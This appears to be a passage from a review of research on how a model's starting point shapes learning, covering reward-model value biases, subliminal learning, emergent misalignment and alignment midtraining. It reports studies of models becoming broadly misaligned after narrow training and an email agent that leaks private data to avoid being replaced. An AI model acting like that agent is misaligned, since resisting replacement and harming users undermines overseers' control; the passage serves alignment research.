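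*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure depended only on which inputs are related, while the global measures also depended on how strongly they are related. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each network, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, then counts the links that the networks share. After the correction, this overlap also grew with the models' capability, but it grew less when the links' lengths also had to match.

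Shi, Han and colleagues questioned both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They found that about 88% of the links shared by the networks join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also argued that the correction can remove a global trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and global similarity into −0.85, a drop they could predict by looking at each model separately. This happens when the correction is applied to the best match over all layers, because the level that chance can reach differs between models. When they compared fixed layers instead, global similarity still changed with size in the same direction as before the correction. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

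Networks with very similar representations may still reason differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the representation whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to encode problems similarly but work out the answers differently.

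Usama and Chang also found that untrained networks with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training can reduce it. But the scores don't include Gröger and colleagues' correction, and chance similarity is high when each representation contains far more numbers than there are test problems. Language models commonly use thousands of numbers per representation, and this study used 800 problems. The results are therefore better evidence that a high raw score means little than that training makes networks less similar.

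### Why more data can strengthen a bias

If two fixed hypotheses fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. With neural networks, more data can shift the odds between two solutions even when both fit it equally well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains why. Many settings of a network's weights compute almost the same function, so each solution corresponds to a region of settings. As data accumulates, some of these regions shrink faster than others, which shifts the odds.

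Suppose a network has a single weight, and that two regions of its possible values, one steep and one flat, each contain a perfect solution. Moving the weight a distance d from the solution adds d² to the average error per example in the steep region, but only d⁴ in the flat one. After n examples, the posterior is concentrated on weights whose extra error is below about 1/n. These lie within about 1/√n of the solution in the steep region and 1/n^(1/4) in the flat one. If both regions start with the same prior density, the odds in favour of the flat region are therefore about n^(1/4) to 1. They reach 10 to 1 after 10,000 examples and 100 to 1 after 100 million, even though both solutions fit every example equally well.

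Watanabe's formula extends this to large networks. A region's free energy is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight before normalisation, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. For large n,

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the average error per example of the region's best solution and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the region shrinks. It is 1/2 for the steep region above and 1/4 for the flat one. For an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, it is d/2. The logarithm of the odds between two solutions is the difference between their free energies:

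ln(odds for the simple solution) ≈ n × (L of the complex one − L of the simple one) + (λ of the complex one − λ of the simple one) × ln n

The "simple" solution here is the one with the smaller λ. Suppose the difference is 50. The table compares two cases, leaving out the formula's smaller terms. In the first, both solutions fit equally well. In the second, the simple solution's error is higher by 0.01 per example.

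| Training examples | Log odds for the simple solution, equal fit | Log odds for the simple solution, slightly worse fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345 | 335 |
| 10,000 | 461 | 361 |
| 54,500 | 545 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 576 | −424 |

When the solutions fit equally well, more data makes the learner increasingly certain of the simple one. If the simple one fits slightly worse, the learner prefers it until it has seen about 54,500 examples, then switches abruptly to the more accurate one. So enough data overcomes the bias only if the more accurate solution fits that data better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that the simple solution could be misaligned, even where the training data fully specifies aligned behaviour.

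The value of λ depends on how the weights produce the function, and therefore on the architecture. Suppose one architecture has a smaller λ for the correct question-forming rule and another has a smaller λ for the rule that moves the first auxiliary. If the training data never separates the rules, two Bayesian learners with these architectures would each become more certain of a different rule as they saw more of the same data. This is consistent with the merging theorems, because the learners would disagree only about kinds of questions they had never seen.

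### How closely does real training follow the theory?

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner, which compares all regions at once, but gradient descent follows a single path. We can picture a network's error as the height of a landscape over all possible weights. A run can settle in one valley even if a flatter one exists elsewhere. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes evidence of separate valleys, with the BERT runs that had learned grammar in different ones from those that had learned the shortcut.

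If λ differs enough between two equally accurate solutions, the theory would lead us to expect almost every run to find the simpler one. But the 50 networks that learned to form questions from mixed data split between two rules. This shows that chance can play a larger part in real training than a very lopsided posterior would suggest, though it isn't a clean test of the theory because Qin and colleagues did not measure λ for the rules. The formula also holds only in the limit of large n and under technical conditions. It leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n or not at all, including the effect of the prior, and these can matter when the solutions are closely matched.

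Still, real training often moves from simple solutions to complex ones, as the theory predicts for growing amounts of data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment in which transformers learned to fit lines to examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then ended at one with a higher λ that memorised the training tasks.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the error with regret, the difference between the reward an agent earns and the most it could earn. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent by gradient descent to find a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the rounds and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved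 up and left at random. Later it headed straight for the top-left area, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. In the last stage it went directly to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, the regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose. Elliott and colleagues call the link between the theory and gradient descent conjectural, but their agent spent a long stage heading for a corner even though it had only ever been rewarded for reaching the cheese.

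## Does the same value training give different models the same values?

Developers usually build the reward models used in post-training from language models. They replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, then train the model on people's comparisons between answers. This training uses the same model of noisy choice as inverse reinforcement learning, in which people prefer the higher-scoring answer more often when the difference in scores is larger. If the comparisons determine what the scores should be, reward models built on different language models should score answers similarly.

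### "Freedom" and "Love"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading public reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to variations of "Freedom".

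For the new study, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They sorted the answers with a dictionary from psychology that lists words about agency (achieving one's own goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships with others, such as "friends"). For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect what each model treats as good, not just which words it scores highly in any answer.

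The difference is one of degree, because both groups of models favored communion words over agency words. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3. Christian and colleagues also found that Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the differences were the same for the best and worst things, so those differences are weaker evidence about values.

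The ten public models also differed in size and training. Most of the Gemma-based ones had 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. So the team had to train its own reward models to find out how much the base model mattered.

### The same comparisons on different base models

Christian and colleagues trained small versions of Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with identical settings. The models' developers had already trained them to follow instructions. For one pair of models, the researchers used Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 comparisons. For other pairs, they used 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection.

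In the Skywork pair, the gap in agency and communion scores was widest at the start of training and narrowed as the two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "decision". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. Training went through the data twice, so the rankings settled before the models had been trained on every comparison once.

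Using more comparisons helped, but not in every case:

| Base models of the reward models | Comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, in a regularised design | Over 630,000 | Still large |

Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma did. In the Skywork run, this preference didn't shrink and may have grown. The models in the last row came from another team, whose design penalises changes that would damage a reward model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this penalty may also preserve the base model's biases, but they didn't test that separately.

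People mostly compare answers to more ordinary requests, so the comparisons probably contain little information about whether freedom is greater than love. If so, many ways of scoring those two words fit the data about equally well, and little in the data would lead training to change the scores that a model starts with. The reward models in the study performed similarly on a standard test despite their differences, which is another example of underspecification.

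These experiments show that the base model matters, but they don't identify which part of it is responsible. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in both pretraining data and architecture, and the versions in the study also differed in size and later training. Instruction training can't be the whole explanation, because the same difference between agency and communion appears in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assign to these words. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining data alone can have a lasting effect of this kind in models that share an architecture.

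### Why regularised training keeps the starting point

If developers trained the main model to maximise the reward model's score alone, it could learn answers that exploit errors in the reward model. They therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, and maximise

average reward − (1/β) × relative entropy between the trained model and the base model

where β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. Christian and colleagues give the solution. For any prompt, the best trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

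π_base × exp(βr)

where π_base is the base model's probability for the answer and r is its reward. For two answers, this means that

trained odds = base odds × exp(β × difference in reward)

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's odds in place of the prior odds and the exponential in place of the likelihood ratio. Suppose two base models must choose between "freedom" and "love" as the greatest thing. The first gives "freedom" odds of 9 to 1, and the second gives it 1 to 9. Both then train on the same reward, which favours "freedom":

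| β × difference in reward | Factor applied to the odds | First model's probability of "freedom" | Second model's probability of "freedom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 96% | 25% |
| 2.2 | 9 | 99% | 50% |
| 4.6 | 100 | 99.9% | 92% |

The first model's odds are 81 times the second's in every row. As in the number game, the models agree only when the shared factor is large enough to bring their probabilities close together despite this ratio. If both answers earn the same reward, the original difference between the models does not change.

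In Bayesian learning, more data can keep increasing the likelihood ratio, but longer training doesn't increase the factor here because the formula already describes the model at the end of successful training. To bring the two models closer, a developer would need a larger difference in reward or a weaker penalty. Real training only approximates this solution, so models may end up nearer to the base model or further from it than the formula predicts.

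Reward models that inherit biases can even increase the difference between the main models. Suppose the odds of "freedom" start at 9 to 1 in the first model and 1 to 9 in the second. If the first model's reward model multiplies its odds by 3 and the second model's divides them by 3, the odds become 27 to 1 and 1 to 27, so the ratio between them grows from 81 to 729. For this reason, Christian and colleagues argue that regularisation is only half of the problem.

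The formula also works backwards. Given any two language models, we can treat one as the result of training the other, and calculate the reward that would have produced it:

implied reward = (1/β) × ln(second model's probability ÷ first model's probability) + a constant

Christian and colleagues used a version of this to compare seven Llama models, with up to 70 billion weights, and three Gemma models. They weighted each token by its average probability under the two models, so that tokens neither model would produce didn't affect the result. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairs. The gap generally grew with model size, even though larger models trained on the same text tend to make more similar predictions.

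### Preferences that pass through numbers

The comparisons are at least about what people want. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a preference from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for their favourite animal, these students sometimes choose cats far more often than before training. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* notes that such transfer is less surprising if the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens, but here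 it learns only from the numbers the teacher produced.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud's team explained this by showing that, under suitable conditions, when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did and learns to copy the teacher's outputs, its weights move in a direction aligned with the teacher's own changes.

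A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose both weights start at 0, the network's liking for cats equals a, and its output on number lists equals a + b. Training the teacher to like cats raises its a to 1, which also raises its output on numbers to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns to match that output. Gradient descent raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each, so the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for cats without seeing anything about cats. In a network that started from different weights, a might not affect the output on numbers, in which case the same training would leave its liking for cats unchanged.

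On this account, what a student learns from a dataset depends on its starting point. Two students could train on the same numbers, with one picking up a preference and the other learning only the numbers.

### What do the teacher and student have to share?

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues tested the explanation by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They used small Pythia models and models from another family, OLMo. They trained each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. Each student then learned from 10,000 of the teacher's number lists, while a control student learned from lists that the same base model wrote before this training. The gain is the student's probability for the chosen animal minus the control student's.

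| What the teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Everything (same base model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights, but not pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
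| Pretraining text, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Other pairs** | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians cover only successful runs, in which the student gives the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student does for the same pair of models. The median of 0.8 points therefore leaves out the 81% of runs in its row that failed, while the median of 35.3 leaves out only 3%. Because Tang and colleagues tried many training settings, some students would beat every control by luck. But 5,010 runs succeeded in the Pythia row where the models shared neither property, and when the researchers randomly swapped the labels of students and controls, the count exceeded 586 only 5% of the time.

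Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require the same initial weights, data order, pretraining text, size or architecture. But it was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A gain of 0.8 points is small in absolute terms, although the Pythia models of this size initially gave the animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%. A few runs had much larger gains, including 61 points for one pair that shared neither property.

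When Tang and colleagues compared all the runs, including the failures, sharing initial weights clearly helped in Pythia, while sharing only the data order did not. In OLMo, neither the initial weights nor the pretraining text made a detectable difference on its own. Shared initial weights may therefore explain part of the advantage of using the same model, but not all transfer.

Tang and colleagues also discovered that three public Pythia runs labelled as having their own initial weights had switched to the original model's weights after the first step. They trained replacements, but the mistake may affect other studies that used these runs to separate the effect of initial weights from that of data order.

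Part of the signal is how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models.

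The base model matters much less if the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. In another experiment, the students wrote ordinary text without animals, and the teachers supplied probabilities for every possible next token. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. However, the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" at every position. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the transfer and almost eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes. Much of this transfer between models may therefore come directly from the probabilities for animal names, a simpler explanation than the transfer through numbers requires.

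Most of these experiments used models with 160 million weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text. Preferences for animals, trees and colours are also much simpler than the values developers care about.

### Does it depend on low-rank training?

Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that leaves a network's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank limits how complicated the correction can be. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

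Nief and colleagues found that transfer in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Transfer peaked at other ranks for other animals, and it disappeared when training could change all the weights.

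The result also depended on the prompt used in the test. The wolf students had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen. Removing that instruction from the test cut the rank-32 figure from 50% to 13%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of the training settings.

Later results suggest that low-rank training makes transfer easier but isn't necessary for it. Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of small Pythia students with two optimisers. Students trained with plain gradient descent acquired the teacher's preference, though more weakly than with LoRA. Those trained with AdamW, the more common choice, did not acquire it at any of eight learning rates, even though the training changed them considerably. In this case, the optimiser determined whether students with the same starting weights and data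 acquired the preference.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports little decline at higher ranks in a newer Qwen model that also handles images. Its students learned from 100,000 number lists, ten times as many as in the other experiments. Training made answers that expressed the teacher's preference about 48 times as probable at rank 8 and about 31 times at rank 256. When all their weights were trained, students of a teacher that preferred cats also generated cats more often than the original model did.

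Differences in tuning could explain some of the disagreement. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the best learning rate depends on the rank, so it tunes the rate separately for each rank and for full training. Without separate tuning, an effect may fail to appear only because the learning rate was badly chosen. The amount of data may matter too, since Tang and colleagues cite work in which full training passed on a preference only with far more than 10,000 examples.

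The same caution applies to the reward models, which Christian and colleagues trained with LoRA at rank 32. Full training might have left a larger or smaller gap between Llama and Gemma.

### Values or surface features?

Models from different developers can also have the same bias. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models conclude about people when a value and a superficial feature explain their choices equally well. In one example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to be family doctors. An assistant could infer that the patient wants explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors.

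The benchmark creates many such cases. In each one, a user repeatedly chooses an option with one value and one surface feature over an option with a different value and feature. For example, the user may always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. The test then swaps the features, and the model must predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The score is the share of cases in which the model follows the value rather than the feature, so random guessing scores 0.5.

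Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored 0.30 on average, and every one scored below 0.5. The average barely changed with the number of examples, from 0.31 with the fewest to 0.30 with forty. We should expect this if the models weigh two fixed hypotheses that fit every example equally well. Their preference for surface features must come from what they learned earlier, or from how they interpret the task.

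Instructions had a limited effect. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The larger model in a family usually did no better than the smaller one. The value made more difference, with scores of 0.51 when the user favoured tradition and 0.42 when the user favoured universalism.

Pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average. If two models each followed the value in a random 30% of cases, they would agree only 58% of the time, so the models tended to follow the value in the same cases. Agreement was slightly higher between models from the same developer (77%) than between models from different developers (72%). The models reached similar conclusions from different starting points, but they mostly agreed in following the surface feature rather than the value.

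A low score doesn't always mean the model is wrong, because the examples don't show which explanation is right, and some people choose for superficial reasons. The people who checked the scenarios predicted 91% of the choices correctly, but they already knew which value the user preferred. The models also did well when they had this information, so they seem to struggle with inferring the value. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and they saw the examples only in a prompt. The results therefore show the biases of models that were already trained, and training on similar choices could have a different effect.

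### When narrow training spreads

Training a well-behaved model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. The examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "give risky financial advice", and a broad one, such as "give harmful answers". A model that learns the broad rule must have some bias towards it.

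*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the outcome depends on the training process, the starting model and the data. The researchers trained Qwen models with 32 billion weights on several narrow datasets and tested them on three sets of questions, the largest with 1,414. They collected at least 50 answers to each question, and other language models rated how harmless each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100.

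Changing the learning rate schedule made little difference. When tested on more than 200 questions, a run that fitted the risky financial advice better than another was never more than about five points safer. The team found no sign that an easy change of schedule would lead the model to learn the narrow rule instead.

Zhang and colleagues studied the earlier model's influence using the pretrained version of Qwen, from before its training as an assistant. If narrow training uncovers existing tendencies, the questions that this version answered most harmfully should also be the ones that the misaligned models answered most harmfully. The average correlation was about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for roughly 9% of the variation between questions. The model's internal representations of the questions from before the narrow training were better predictors, explaining between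 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores.

This is only weak evidence that the pretrained model's tendencies matter. Some questions may invite harmful answers from any model, and the internal representations would reflect that too. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the misaligned models with a pretrained model from another family, which would help separate the two explanations. This part of the study also used only Qwen models and low-rank training.

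The data also mattered. The narrow datasets didn't all make the model go wrong on the same questions to the same degree, as they would have if the earlier model alone determined the result. In one comparison, the team used real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers made the model more broadly misaligned than training on the best-rated answers to the same questions, although both had some effect.

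The effect of narrow training also seems to depend on the earlier model and the data in combination. Narrow training changed the internal representations of the test questions in much the same directions as those of the training questions, and the match was closer for test questions whose representations had overlapped more with the training questions beforehand. Two models that represent the same questions differently might therefore learn the same bad advice but apply it to different questions, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this across model families.

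## Can a curriculum make up for a different starting point?

A developer who can't change a learner's starting point may still be able to choose data that cancels it out. In theory this can work perfectly, but data that corrects one learner may push another further from the target.

### The best lesson depends on the pupil

Suppose a teacher wants the sceptic and the optimist from the coin example to give heads a probability of 1/2, and can show them any flips. The sceptic starts with a Beta(1, 8) prior, so seven heads take it to Beta(8, 8). The optimist starts with Beta(8, 1), so seven tails take it to Beta(8, 8) too, and the two then agree about everything. But the sceptic's lesson would make the optimist worse:

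| Lesson | Sceptic's probability of heads | Optimist's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 89% |
| Seven heads | 50% | 94% |
| Seven tails | 6% | 50% |
| 171 heads and 171 tails | 49% | 51% |

A lesson that suits both learners has to be much longer, and no shared lesson makes their forecasts exactly equal.

The design of such lessons is called machine teaching. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) studies how a teacher who knows the goal should choose data for a Bayesian learner, and shows that teaching can take far fewer examples than ordinary learning. The same theory describes an attacker who poisons the data to mislead the learner. *Know Thy Student* (2022) measures a lesson by its length and calls the length of the shortest lesson the teaching dimension. For either learner here, the teaching dimension is seven.

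The coin teacher knows each pupil's prior and learning rule. *On educating machines* (2019) considers the need for this knowledge a limitation of Zhu's general 2015 framework. Even a teacher with this knowledge may struggle to find the best lesson, because it has to search through possible sets of examples and work out what the pupil would learn from each. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten examples from a thousand. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) notes that existing software can solve some problems with short lessons.

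No sequence of coin flips can teach a learner that the coin's bias is 0.7 if the learner is certain that it is at most 0.5. A lesson can also fail if the learner knows how the teacher chose the flips. If the sceptic knew that it would see seven heads whatever the coin's bias, those flips would be equally probable under every bias, and it would learn nothing about the bias from them.

### When the order matters

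Rearranging the flips makes no difference to the sceptic or the optimist, but order can matter in gradient descent. Suppose a network has a single weight, which is also its prediction, and each training step moves the weight halfway towards the latest example. If the weight starts at 0.5, the examples 1 and then 0 move it to 0.75 and then 0.375. In reverse order, they move it to 0.25 and then 0.625. The later example has more influence in both cases.

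In this network, the curriculum soon outweighs the starting point. Each step halves the influence of the initial weight, so after 20 examples that weight accounts for less than a millionth of the prediction. The starting point can have a more lasting effect in larger networks. The BERT runs that learned grammar and those that learned a shortcut ended in separate valleys of the error landscape, and more of the same data may not move a run out of its valley.

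### Would a good upbringing be enough?

People have often proposed raising an AI like a child in a loving family so that it becomes kind. The main objection is that the effect of an upbringing depends on what children are like to begin with. Wolves and chimpanzees raised in human homes don't acquire human values.

An animal can grow thicker fur in cold weather only if it already has a way to detect the cold and a mechanism that responds by growing fur. Similarly, a parent's kindness may trigger responses that evolution built into children. Children also do more than copy what they encounter, since those who grow up hearing a mixture of simplified languages can develop a creole, which has a full grammar that their parents' speech lacked. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no built-in responses to kindness, so a loving family might teach it to predict people better but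 wouldn't change its goal.

One proposal is to work out how human social instincts operate, build similar ones into an AI's reward system, and then give the AI suitable experiences. On this view, the instincts and the experiences are both necessary. Early experience may matter less than the reward system for an AI that keeps learning after its release, because the AI could drop any habits that only its upbringing rewarded, much as people often change after leaving home. But early experience would still matter if the AI took irreversible actions, or modified itself to preserve its early goals, before it had time to change.

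A more hopeful argument is that parents succeed because they understand children's inductive biases. If a boy scowls as he agrees to tidy his room for a reward, his parents can guess that he will stop tidying when the rewards stop. A developer who understood neural networks this well could choose experiences that lead to good values, even if some rewards were imperfect.

However, parents don't need much understanding to pass on their values. They share genes with their children, usually raise them in surroundings like those they grew up in, and influence them even when they aren't trying to teach. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a teacher could do as well with a very different pupil. Unlike parents, developers can choose the pupil's rewards and learning rule, but doing so changes the starting point rather than making up for it with a curriculum.

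Both sides of this argument mostly concern an AI that starts with little knowledge of people. A language model has already learned a lot about human behaviour from pretraining, including how people expect AI systems to behave. Developers can change what it learns during pretraining.

### Teaching a model what to expect of AI

The full alignment pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each one chose the badly behaved action, before any post-training:

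| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with the good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

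The model that had read extra documents about AI behaving badly was also better than the ordinary one after post-training, although it had been worse before. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, post-training can reverse the effect of an earlier lesson instead of just weakening it.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the models received the synthetic documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data. Some models received the documents only during midtraining, and others only in a short extra phase at the very end. Both groups received about a tenth as many documents as the models that were given them throughout.

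Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they changed the model's choices. This fits the one-weight example, in which recent data counts most. After post-training, the pattern was less clear. The model that had seen good examples throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had seen them only at the end. A small number of good examples at the end therefore gave most of the benefit of including them throughout. But Tice and colleagues trained only one architecture and did not repeat the runs with other random seeds, so small differences like this two-point gap may be due to chance.

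OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same collection of documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI behaving well, another trained on 230,000 about AI behaving badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

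The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios, the three models came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In tests based on conversations, the two models trained on documents about AI scored about the same on all but two measures, and both did at least as well as the third model on every measure. One of the two exceptions was a test of concern for human well-being, where the model trained on documents about AI behaving badly did better. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

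OpenAI's researchers think the documents may have made alignment failures more salient to the model, so that later training taught good behaviour more efficiently. This would explain why the good and bad examples had similar effects. The study doesn't show why its results were weaker than Tice and colleagues', because the model, the amount of data and the later training all differed.

### The same examples with different reasons

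Developers can also use midtraining to tell a model why it should behave in a certain way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on different documents about an AI's intended values. The AI prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable in one set of documents, and because they are American in the other. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which an assistant expresses these preferences, for example by choosing cream cheese over Brie.

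The first copy then preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. The cheese examples fit both explanations, so they give a Bayesian learner little reason to favour either. The documents had already shifted the odds between them, so in effect one part of the curriculum set the starting point for the next.

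Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking private data. They trained two Qwen models with 32 billion weights on documents explaining how an AI should think about its own replacement, then on simple conversations that showed good behaviour. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

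With enough of these conversations, up to 80,000, the newer Qwen model did about as well without the documents as with them, and both versions took almost no harmful actions. A large enough curriculum removed any visible effect of the different starting points, although a harder test might have detected one.

### How quickly contrary examples win

Even if a model's starting point decides how it reads ambiguous examples, that starting point may have little influence once the examples favour one reading. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the right crew under the charter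 was also the cheapest.

On new voyages where the charter ruled out the cheapest crew, GLM-4.5-Air, a large model, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read documents about the charter, and picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read documents about prices. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first figure fell to 13% and the second to 46%, even though the documents had contained 190 million tokens, counting repeats.

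This is less surprising from a Bayesian point of view. The ambiguous examples leave the odds between the two motives unchanged, however many there are. If each contrary example multiplied the odds by only 1.1, 164 of them would multiply the odds by about six million. The amount of evidence in the examples is what counts, and nearly all of it was in the contrary 2% of this training set.

Asking the models about their motives would not have exposed the change, because the charter-trained models discussed and endorsed the charter at about the same rate with or without the contrary examples. But after seeing only the ambiguous examples, the charter-trained model stuck to its rules however much it had to give up to follow them, whereas after also seeing the contrary ones, it broke its rules more often as that sacrifice grew.

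Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the later examples leave out. They trained models on assignments that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Every model learned those five, even without reading about the charter. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time if it had read the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit was smaller still when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

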